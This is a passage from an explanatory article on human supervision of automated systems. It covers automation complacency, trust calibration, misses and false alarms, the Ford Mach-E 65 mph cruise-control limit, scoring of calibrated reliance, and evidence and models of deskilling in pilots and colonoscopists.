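### Can a more reliable system let more failures through?

If people check a more reliable system less carefully, more cases can end as uncaught failures, as these invented numbers show:

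| Reliability | Share of failures the supervisor catches | Cases ending as uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 98% | 40% | 1.2% |

The less reliable system fails two and a half times as often as the more reliable one. The more reliable system therefore leads to more missed failures only if its supervisor misses over 50 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for the less reliable system.

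Raising a system's reliability from 95 to 98 percent can let more failures through only if the supervisor was fairly vigilant to begin with. A supervisor who caught just half of the 95 percent system's failures would miss failures in 2.5 percent of cases, while the 98 percent system would fail in only 2 percent even if nobody checked it. A system that is right 99.9 percent of the time can't let through more than one failure per 1,000 cases, however inattentive its supervisor.

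In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection rates between people whose automation was constantly 87.5 percent reliable and people whose automation was constantly 56.25 percent reliable. With 24 participants divided among four conditions, the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference. But the less reliable automation failed seven times in ten minutes and the more reliable one only twice. Users of the more reliable automation would have missed more failures in total only if they were more than three and a half times as likely to miss each one. That is impossible if the other group missed more than 29 percent of failures, as its low detection rate implies. The more reliable automation therefore left fewer failures undetected, even though people monitored it poorly.

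The comparison with the alternating automation had the opposite result. That system was about 72 percent reliable on average, so a person who caught 80 percent of its failures would let through 5.6 percent of all faults. Someone using the constant 87.5 percent system would have to catch 55 percent of its failures to do as well. Detection in the constant group stayed low, so the less reliable system probably gave the better result overall. Parasuraman and colleagues report that person and machine together caught more faults with the alternating automation than with the constant kind. A loss of detection can therefore outweigh a gain in reliability. In this case, though, the unchanging failure rate seems to have stopped people from looking, since the level of reliability made no measurable difference.

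Other experiments compare performance with and without an aid. The students in Skitka's flight simulator did worse with a very reliable aid than without one, although such an overall score depends on how many failures the researchers put into the session. But in the 2012 experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, even the worst alarm improved detection overall.

None of these experiments tested automation as reliable as a good autopilot. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit performance even when automation is between 99 and 100 percent reliable, but this would be hard to show with their method. At 16 faults every ten minutes, automation that missed one fault in 1,000 would fail about once in ten hours, but each participant spent only two hours at the simulator. The paradox is possible, but the evidence doesn't show that it is common, and the evidence is weakest for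 the systems people worry about most.

### When checking less is sensible

A clerk who checks a better program less often may be using time well, as Lijo's model implies, so a missed failure doesn't prove the clerk was careless. Moray and Inagaki made this argument in 2000. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigation, quotes their objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. They proposed working out the best possible rate of checking for the task and calling people complacent only if they check less often than that.

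People who miss many faults may still be checking as often as they should. In the 1993 gauge task, an uncaught fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at each gauge every 20 seconds would see only half of the faults. That might still be the best use of their attention if the joystick and fuel tasks mattered more. The researchers had told participants to focus on those two tasks because the gauges would be automated, but had also asked them to supervise the automation. A low detection rate could therefore be partly due to people following instructions.

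Efficient allocation of attention probably doesn't explain everything. All the groups had the same instructions, and the people who caught over 80 percent of failures did not do significantly worse on the other two tasks. People whose automation consistently missed seven faults in 16 had more reason to check it than people whose automation alternated in reliability, who faced four or five failures in an average block. Yet they seem to have caught a smaller share of the failures, when efficient allocation should have led them to catch a larger one.

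*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds the way with the lowest cost. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a higher-cost way. This supports the charge of complacency, but the result may depend heavily on the cost the model assigns to a missed failure. The model's best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in most cost calculations a check is worth less when failures are rarer.

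In one experiment, poor checking looked more like general inattention than a choice to put effort into other tasks. Gawron describes the experiment, in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while doing two tasks by hand. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency did worse both at monitoring and at one of the manual tasks, tracking a target. If they had checked less in order to do the manual work better, their tracking should have been better. Their complacency scores also correlated with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday mental lapses such as overlooking road signs (0.71).

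The stakes in a laboratory are also low. Manzey and colleagues paid their students €70 for completing the study, and the space capsule was simulated, so following a bad diagnosis put no one in danger. Skipping a few readings may have been reasonable for the students, though it would be reckless for someone supervising a real life-support system. An accident investigator can't conclude that an operator was complacent just because they missed a failure. The investigator would also need to know how often the system failed, what else the operator had to do and what the consequences of a missed failure would be.

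### Noticing that a system has got worse

Even a well-chosen rate of checking becomes wrong if the system gets worse without notice. For example, a software update might make the office's program slightly worse at reading receipts, and the clerk could learn of it only by noticing more errors than usual. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how large such a decline must be before people report it.

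The study's 60 participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first got used to an aid that was 75 or 90 percent reliable, usually over 60 screens. They then inspected 100 more, on which the aid's reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. They checked every verdict the aid gave and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had got worse.

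After 40 screens, people had an even chance of having pressed the button if the decline was about 10 points, whichever aid they had started with. After 100 screens, the decline needed for an even chance was 2.5 points for people who had started with the 75 percent aid and 4.6 points for those who had started with the 90 percent aid. Tan and colleagues suggest that early reliability sets a strong expectation, so people put the first extra errors down to chance.

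That sounds like complacency, but the fitted curves tell a more favourable story about the people with the better aid. They imply these chances that a typical participant had reported a failure by the hundredth screen:

| Decline in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the 90 percent aid missed more of the small declines than people with the 75 percent aid, but they falsely reported a decline far less often and were at least as good at noticing a large one. Overall, they were better at distinguishing a worsening aid from a stable one. Their task was also easier, because a five-point decline increases a 90 percent aid's errors by half, from 10 to 15 in 100 screens, but increases a 75 percent aid's errors by only a fifth, from 25 to 30.

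These results are probably close to the best people can do, because the participants knew the aid might get worse and checked all its verdicts. Even so, 40 screens would pass before half of them reported that the aid's accuracy had dropped from 90 to 80 percent. In that time, the aid would make about eight errors instead of four. A clerk who checked one claim in ten would have to process about 400 claims to see as much evidence.

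## How errors change trust, and what calibrated reliance means

A clerk who notices that a program has got worse may trust it less but use it just as much, because typing every invoice by hand would take too long. Lee and See therefore distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is what the person does, such as sending the program's figures without checking them.

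People can also trust automation without relying on it, for example when an operator lacks the time to set up an automatic controller. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

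In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. A model combining their trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much they used the controllers.

Some researchers prefer to measure behaviour directly. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues that observable actions are more useful for prediction than attitudes, which researchers have to infer. But behaviour is also ambiguous, since a clerk who accepts every figure from a program may trust it or may just want to finish work sooner.

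### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well a person's trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between that trust and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A clerk's trust has poor resolution if they rate it at 80 out of 100 for a program that is right 70 percent of the time and only 83 for one that is right 99 percent of the time.

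Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or moment. With high functional specificity, a clerk trusts the program to read totals but not dates if it reads only totals well. With high temporal specificity, the clerk trusts it less on a morning when the scanner glass is dirty.

Trust can be right on average and still attach to the wrong cases. Suppose a program reads 80 printed invoices and 20 handwritten ones, and gets 80 of the 100 right. It misreads two of the printed invoices and 18 of the handwritten ones. Three clerks each expect it to get 80 right, so each accepts 80 of its figures and carefully checks the other 20:

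| Invoices the clerk checks | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 handwritten ones | 18 | 2 |
| 20 chosen at random | 4 on average | 16 on average |
| 20 printed ones from unfamiliar suppliers | 2 at most | 18 at least |

All three clerks would report the same well-calibrated trust on a questionnaire, and a log would show them relying on the program equally often. But the clerk who checks unfamiliar suppliers trusts the program with handwriting, which it can hardly read, and doubts it on print, which it reads well. Calibrated reliance means depending on a system when it is likely to be right and not otherwise. Only the clerk who checks the handwritten invoices comes close to this. If nothing about an invoice indicated whether the program had misread it, no clerk could do better than check at random.

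### What a failure does to trust

Lee and Moray (1992) tested how single faults affect trust. As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after both faults.

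Lee and See explain that the effect of such a fault is largest immediately and then fades roughly exponentially. If half of the remaining loss disappeared with each trial, for example, a fault that lowered trust by four points would leave it two points down after one trial and one point down after two. If the fault persists, as a software bug does, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

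Trust may not recover fully even when the automation does. An operator who loses faith in an automatic pump may switch to manual control, and then has no chance to see that the pump has improved. Small differences in trust between operators can grow in the same way, because only those who trust the automation enough to leave it on see it succeed.

Yang and colleagues studied more frequent failures. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then gave them 40 trials in which they had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, participants chose a picture, saw the recommendation of an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures again changed trust more than its successes did.

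This imbalance is partly sound reasoning, though it looks like a bias. Suppose a person thinks an aid is equally likely to be 95 percent or 70 percent reliable. One success should raise their confidence in the higher figure from 50 to about 58 percent, but one failure should lower it to about 14 percent, because failures are six times as common at 70 percent reliability.

Other changes in trust are harder to justify. A wrong recommendation reduced trust in the aid more when the person's final answer was also wrong, although the aid had made the same mistake either way. It also reduced trust marginally more when the person had picked the right picture unaided.

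In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported a related effect among people searching for targets with an automated aid. People trusted the aid less when it made errors on easy cases than when it failed only on difficult ones, and they disagreed with it more on the difficult cases, where they most needed help. This would be reasonable with a human colleague, since someone who overlooks obvious targets will probably overlook subtle ones too. The same inference is less reliable for machines, which can do poorly at tasks people find easy and well at tasks people find hard.

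People may also expect too much at the start. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people considered an automated aid trustworthy at first, but distrusted even a reliable aid after seeing it make errors, unless they had an explanation of why it might err. The explanation increased trust even when that trust was unwarranted. Lee and See cite related work by the same group, in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated ones.

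Early experience has a lasting effect on trust. According to Lee and See, trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves. Tan and colleagues similarly found that people who had started with a better aid were slower to report small declines. Estimates of the reliability below which trust drops rapidly range from 60 to 90 percent, so probably no single figure applies in general.

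### Predictable and unpredictable faults

Lee and See cite two studies in which a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant fault. An operator can compensate for a constant fault. If a pump always delivers 10 percent less than its setting, the operator can set it about 11 percent higher and get the right amount. A pump whose output varies unpredictably by 3 percent in either direction is more accurate, but the operator has to keep monitoring it.

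*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) compared repeated and varied failures in a robot that helped 54 people solve six tangram puzzles. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place or failed to grip a piece. Some participants saw the same failure three times, while others saw each kind once. Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness and intelligence fell less when the failure was always the same. Predictability may not be the only reason, because people who saw three different failures also learned that the robot had at least three faults instead of one.

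A system can become more predictable to its users as they gain experience with it, even if it doesn't change. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research on professional dancers who came to trust an erratic robot as they learned to anticipate its behavior, and on logistics workers whose trust in an imperfect AI planner grew as they learned when to adjust its suggestions.

The robot also got better ratings when it acknowledged its failures, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong and left the person to fix it. Drivers seem less forgiving of a car that signals that it has reached its limits. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen with 122 participants, in which trust in driving automation fell significantly after takeover requests as well as after malfunctions. Some loss of trust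 is reasonable if the driver had expected the car to manage the whole trip. But dependable automation is supposed to make a timely request when it reaches its limits, so a driver who treats that request as a malfunction has misjudged the system.

Other evidence suggests that the type of fault has little effect on trust. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated one of the two studies behind Lee and See's claim, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Neither the occurrence of a fault nor its type had much effect on trust in the simulated plant, and trust recovered once the machine worked without errors again. Jieun Lee suggests that users pay more attention to whether a failure is dangerous than to what kind it is. Predictable faults probably do reduce trust less than unpredictable ones, but the experiments are small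 and the difference may be small too.

### Misses and false alarms

A warning system can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and the two errors affect people differently. Researchers use "reliance" in a narrower sense here, to mean doing nothing because the system is silent, and "compliance" to mean acting because it gave an alert.

If a warning light sometimes misses faults, an engineer has to keep checking the gauges the whole time it is off. False alarms take up time when they occur, and people learn from them to respond slowly or not at all, so they may ignore a real alert. A system's reputation also affects how people respond. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

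In their experiment with a joystick and a hard-to-read gauge, published in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether misses reduce only reliance and false alarms reduce only compliance. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. A plausible reason is that people always notice a false alarm but can overlook a miss.

Schuler found that people treat alerts and silences more separately. In the pooled experiments, people followed alerts without checking about 7 percentage points more often when the share of alerts that were real was 10 points higher. They relied on silence without checking about 9 points more often when the share of silences that were correct was 10 points higher. In a further experiment, 125 participants adapted independently to the accuracy of alerts and of silences. The two sets of findings are compatible if people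 respond mainly to the accuracy of each signal but also let false alarms affect their view of the whole system. Designers still can't assume that false alarms won't affect reliance.

False alarms do not always have the expected effect either. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings of both high and low reliability. The paper also mentions a simulator study in which false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something.

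Average rates can hide large differences between people. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students do a joystick task while an aid warned them about threats in drone photographs. The aid was right 70 percent of the time when it gave an alert and 84 percent of the time when it did not. By the end of 100 trials, about 15 people followed nearly every alert without looking at the photographs, and about as many almost never did. The average rate of following alerts without looking rose from 29 to 54 percent over those trials, which could wrongly suggest that people were gradually matching their behaviour to the aid's accuracy.

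Matching would have been a poor strategy anyway. A person who can't check alerts that are right 70 percent of the time will be right 70 percent of the time by following all of them, but only 58 percent of the time by following a random 70 percent.

### Why most alerts can be false

As with the smoke alarm and the rare kitchen fire, most of a warning system's alerts can be false even if the system is very accurate. Suppose a hazard is present in one case in 1,000, and the system detects 99 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

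| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 999 |
| Silence | 1 | 98,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9 percent, are real, but silence is wrong only about once in 99,000 cases. The system therefore warrants almost complete reliance on its silence but very cautious compliance with its alerts. Responding to an alert is worthwhile only when the harm it would prevent is more than about 11 times the burden of responding.

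If the system caught every hazard, the share of its alerts that are real would rise only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise that share to about 50 percent.

Laboratory studies can be misleading about this problem because researchers make hazards common enough to study. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, 32 of the 100 trials contained a threat. The aid detected 21 of those threats and gave nine false alarms in the other 68 trials. If threats were present in only one case in 1,000, only about one alert in 200 from the same aid would be real. A compliance rate from the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat such an aid at work.

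### The 65 mph limit

When false alarms are dangerous, a designer may build a system not to respond to certain hazards at all. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, describes such a decision in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The adaptive cruise control of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E keeps to a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, but Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph.

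Ford was worried about false alarms. At long range, the sensors may mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason can disrupt the traffic behind. A car passes many signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane, so most of the braking could easily have been for false alarms. By ruling out this braking, Ford accepted that the cruise control would miss every stopped vehicle at those speeds.

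Ford's engineers could predict this failure exactly, but drivers could not. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but didn't specifically mention the limit. Experience could also mislead drivers, because the limit applied only to vehicles that the sensors had never registered as moving. A driver who had seen the Ford slow for a car that braked to a halt ahead, or for a stationary queue at 50 mph, would have had good reason to expect it to slow for a stationary vehicle at 70 mph. Hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph, including at speeds where the limit applied.

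The car also had automatic emergency braking. According to the manual, it worked for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, with a caution about conditions such as darkness. Ford told the NTSB, which was investigating two fatal crashes into stationary vehicles, that it did not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed at night. A false warning does less harm than false braking, so the car's collision warning could sound on weaker evidence than the brakes required.

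Drivers needed functional specificity here, which meant trusting the car to handle moving traffic but not stationary vehicles at high speed. A warning in the manual might not have been enough, since drivers would have had to remember it at the right moment. But without that warning, they had little chance of learning the limit except from a near miss.

### How to score calibrated reliance

The rate at which people agree with an aid is a poor measure of calibrated reliance, because the highest score goes to someone who accepts everything. A better method is to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Suppose three people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an aid that is right on 90 of them:

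| How the person uses the aid | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Checks with some skill | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Accepts 90 percent at random | 81 | 1 | 82 |

The person who accepts everything gets as many answers right as the skilled checker, so final accuracy doesn't distinguish them either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in tests where candidates may use an AI assistant, and uses the term "AI floor" for the success rate a candidate can reach with the least effort, such as by handing in the AI's own answer. In this example the floor is 90 percent.

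Peh and colleagues model checking tasks with signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their general readiness to accept advice. The usual measure of this ability, d′, is the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, each converted into standard deviation units. A skilled checker who accepts 90 percent of right advice and 10 percent of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2.6, while someone who accepts 90 percent of both at random has a d′ of zero.

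Signal detection theory can also measure how strongly an alert influences someone. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* estimates how much evidence people require before they report a problem without the system's help, and how much they require when the system shows a red or a green cue. The change with a red cue measures compliance, and the change with a green cue measures reliance.

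Someone who accepts correct advice may not be relying on it, because they might have given the same answer without it. Researchers can account for this by recording the person's answer before showing the advice, as Yang and colleagues did. If there are only two options and the person and the aid disagree, exactly one of them is right, so researchers can count how often people switch when the aid is right and how often they keep their answer when it is wrong.

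A simpler standard compares the aid's overall accuracy with the user's. According to Schuler, Dzindolet and colleagues consider it inappropriate to distrust an aid that is more accurate than its user, or to trust one that is less accurate. This is reasonable if the user can't tell which cases the aid will get wrong. But under this standard, a clerk who gets 75 percent of invoices right alone would be wrong to overrule the program, which gets 80 percent right, even on handwritten invoices, where the clerk should overrule it.

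People often depend on good aids too little to get the most from them. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on diagnostic aids in which people depended more on automation as its reliability rose, but by less than the improvement warranted, so they fell further short of the best possible use. This underuse can occur alongside complacency, since a person may reject sound recommendations on questions they feel sure about and fail to check the aid on questions they find tedious.

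Acceptance and rejection rates also give all errors the same weight, although accepting one wrong drug dose may do more harm than rejecting 50 correct ones. Peh and colleagues cap a candidate's score when it fails seriously, instead of deducting points, so good results on many routine tasks can't make up for a dangerous error.

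## What happens to human skill when failures are rare

People who supervise a reliable system check it less and get less practice at the task itself. If a doctor steps in only when a program fails, a program that fails in 10 percent of cases gives ten chances to practise in every 100 cases, while one that fails in 1 percent gives only one. As Bainbridge warned, the person who takes over when the system fails is then less practised.

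The better program may still result in fewer uncaught failures overall, because it fails much less often. The lost skill matters most when the program stops working altogether, because the doctor then has to handle every case without help.

### What pilots lose

Pilots who rely on automation can lose the manual skill to hold the aircraft on course, the judgement to recognise that an instrument is wrong, or awareness of where the aircraft is. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which classifies the ways teams of people and AI fail, treats lost awareness as a consequence of the same long reliance that erodes skill. But pilots can lose awareness without losing skill, or skill without losing awareness. An expert can lose track of the situation within minutes and recover by studying the instruments, while a pilot who is out of practice may know exactly what is wrong and be unable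 to fix it.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or working out the next navigational step. How well they did these tasks was related to how often their thoughts wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

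Haslbeck and Hoermann found more damage to manual skill in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

These results are compatible, since a pilot can control an aircraft adequately and still be less precise than someone who lands one every day. But neither study followed the same pilots over the years, so the loss of skill in both is an inference from a single test. Long-haul pilots would also land less often than short-haul pilots even without automation.

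### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence from medicine compares the same people before and after they began using automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Under a trial schedule, the centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

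Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more often male, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how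 long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have hurried.

On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This is puzzling because randomised trials have found that such AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out the benefit, or the AI helped less than expected, or something else, such as a change in patients, had lowered the rate on all days.

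Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They knew when the AI was off, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on it had made the doctors less motivated and focused without it. That would be a change in effort, which they might reverse much faster than a loss of ability.

Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics. According to Bauer's *The Institutional Window* (2026), the study also carries a correction that restores an omitted variable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skills through using AI.

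### Later studies of the same question

In a later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across, which is easier to record than adenoma detection but less well validated.

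The six experienced doctors found such growths in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9 percent before using AI, 39.5 percent while using it and 36.3 percent afterward. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first after adjustment for differences between the doctors. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent.

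Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop among the Polish doctors could be temporary, since they were still using AI on other days. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the AI, because it didn't improve their results while it was on.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, also found no decline. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had high detection rates before the centre introduced AI maintained them in unaided colonoscopies.

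Henry and East draw a more worrying conclusion from the same data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, so the AI may be distracting them with trivial growths. Okumura's team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that growths this large are easy to see without AI, so unrecorded differences between the patients are a likelier explanation. The team also thinks the studies of deskilling differ too much to allow a definite conclusion, which seems right. AI may make doctors less careful when they work without it, but nobody has shown that it causes a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy.

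The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Qadir and Mumtaz cite a study in which students who had practised with AI scored 17 percent worse than classmates who had never used it, when both groups took an exam without AI. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models how people come to depend on AI, the gap disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers. The less experienced Norwegian doctors may have avoided the problem for a similar reason. The AI pointed out possible growths, but the doctors still carried out the examination themselves.

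### How much practice is enough?

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models how much a worker must stay involved to keep a skill. Bauer builds on this model in a paper about whether firms can use liability contracts to show clients that their staff remain competent.

Suppose a system fails in a share π of cases, and a person works through a share h of cases instead of leaving them to the system. The person learns at a rate φ, but only from the cases they work on in which the system fails, so learning is proportional to φπh. They forget at a rate γ in the cases they leave to the system, so forgetting is proportional to γ(1 − h). Their skill holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

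h = γ / (φπ + γ)

With invented values of 0.01 for γ and 0.3 for φ, a person supervising a system that fails in 10 percent of cases must work through 25 percent of all cases. If the system fails in only 1 percent of cases, the share is about 77 percent. The person needs more practice when the system is more reliable because they are less likely to learn anything from each case they work on.

This could cancel the benefit of a better program. In the expenses example, with checks that catch 70 percent of failures, 1,000 claims take 7,350 minutes with a 95 percent reliable program and would take 4,670 with a 99 percent reliable one. To satisfy the formula, the clerk would also have to do 40 percent of claims by hand with the first program and 77 percent with the second. The totals would then rise to 8,410 and 8,770 minutes, so the better program would save less time than the worse one.

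### Do people learn only from failures?

The assumption that people learn only from failures is hard to accept for work done by hand. A pilot who lands an aircraft gets the same practice whether or not the autopilot could have landed it. The assumption better suits someone who watches a system and acts only when it fails. Singh and colleagues' measure of involvement includes both closer review and hands-on work, but Bauer's h is the share of cases a person works through instead of approving the system's output.

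Bauer tests a version in which actively checking a correct output also teaches something. If it teaches a fraction c as much as a failure does, the formula becomes

h = γ / (φ[c + π(1 − c)] + γ)

With the same invented values for γ and φ, the required share of cases is:

| System's failure rate | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 1% | 77% | 23% | 6% | 3% |
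| 0.1% | 97% | 25% | 6% | 3% |

The share of cases the person must work through still rises as failures become rarer, unless the person learns as much from a correct case as from a failure. But if the person learns even a tenth as much from a correct case, that share never exceeds 25 percent, however reliable the system is. The better expenses program then has a clear advantage again, at about 5,920 minutes compared with 7,850 for the other program.

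Bauer thinks c is close to zero, citing a study in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. That is evidence that people check badly, but it doesn't measure what they learn from checking well. Casner's pilots who kept their minds on the flight seem to have kept more of their judgement, which is a reason to expect some learning. The value of c probably depends on how people check. A clerk who works out each total before looking at the program's figure gets practice, while one who glances at the figure and clicks "approve" gets almost none.

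Nobody has good estimates of the learning and forgetting rates either. Bauer calculates that radiologists would have to read 92 percent of cases without decisive help from AI to keep their skill, and calls this "an operational requirement, not an aspiration". If c were 0.5, the figure would be 67 percent. But Bauer chose the rates to give a plausible ranking of occupations, and based the high forgetting rate for radiology partly on the disputed Polish study. *The enrichment paradox* also fits a forgetting rate to the Polish result, but acknowledges that using a single point in time leaves no data for testing the model.

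The model also assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, so it can't be used to study the decline of an expert who starts out better than the system. Such experts are often the people an organisation most wants in reserve.

### When it is safe to lose a skill

Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and this rarely causes trouble because calculators are dependable. *The enrichment paradox* suggests that tools like calculators erode little skill, since international maths scores fell by only 5.6 percent over two decades, but this is weak evidence because test scores change for many reasons. A stronger argument is that losing a skill does little harm to a person who never has to step in.

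Van de Sande and colleagues call it "skill reallocation" when a tool reliably takes over part of a task and people turn their attention to the rest. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. They compare it to the use of calculators and autopilots, but of the two, only an autopilot requires its user to be ready to take over.

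Dependable automation can still leave people some work. If a program leaves five invoice fields blank, the clerk has to be able to type the missing amounts, but no longer needs to be good at spotting plausible wrong ones. A firm can also send all its blank fields to one specialist, who gets plenty of practice however rare they are. Singh and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Waymo, whose driverless cars call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. A firm can't send silent failures to a specialist, because nobody knows which cases they are, so every supervisor has to stay able to recognise a failure, even if each sees only one a year.

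Employers may have little reason to pay for that. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't leave invests less in their skills when it expects its AI to become more reliable, because it will need those skills less often. This makes sense if a failure reduces output only a little, as it does in the model. Investing less is much riskier if one failure can crash an aircraft, even though a pilot may need the skill only once in a career.

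## How the SAE levels divide driving between the car and the human

Carmakers have to decide which failures the person in the driver's seat must be ready to handle, and how much warning they will get. Engineers and regulators usually describe these decisions with the SAE levels, which run from 0 to 5. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, first published the scale in 2014 as standard J3016.

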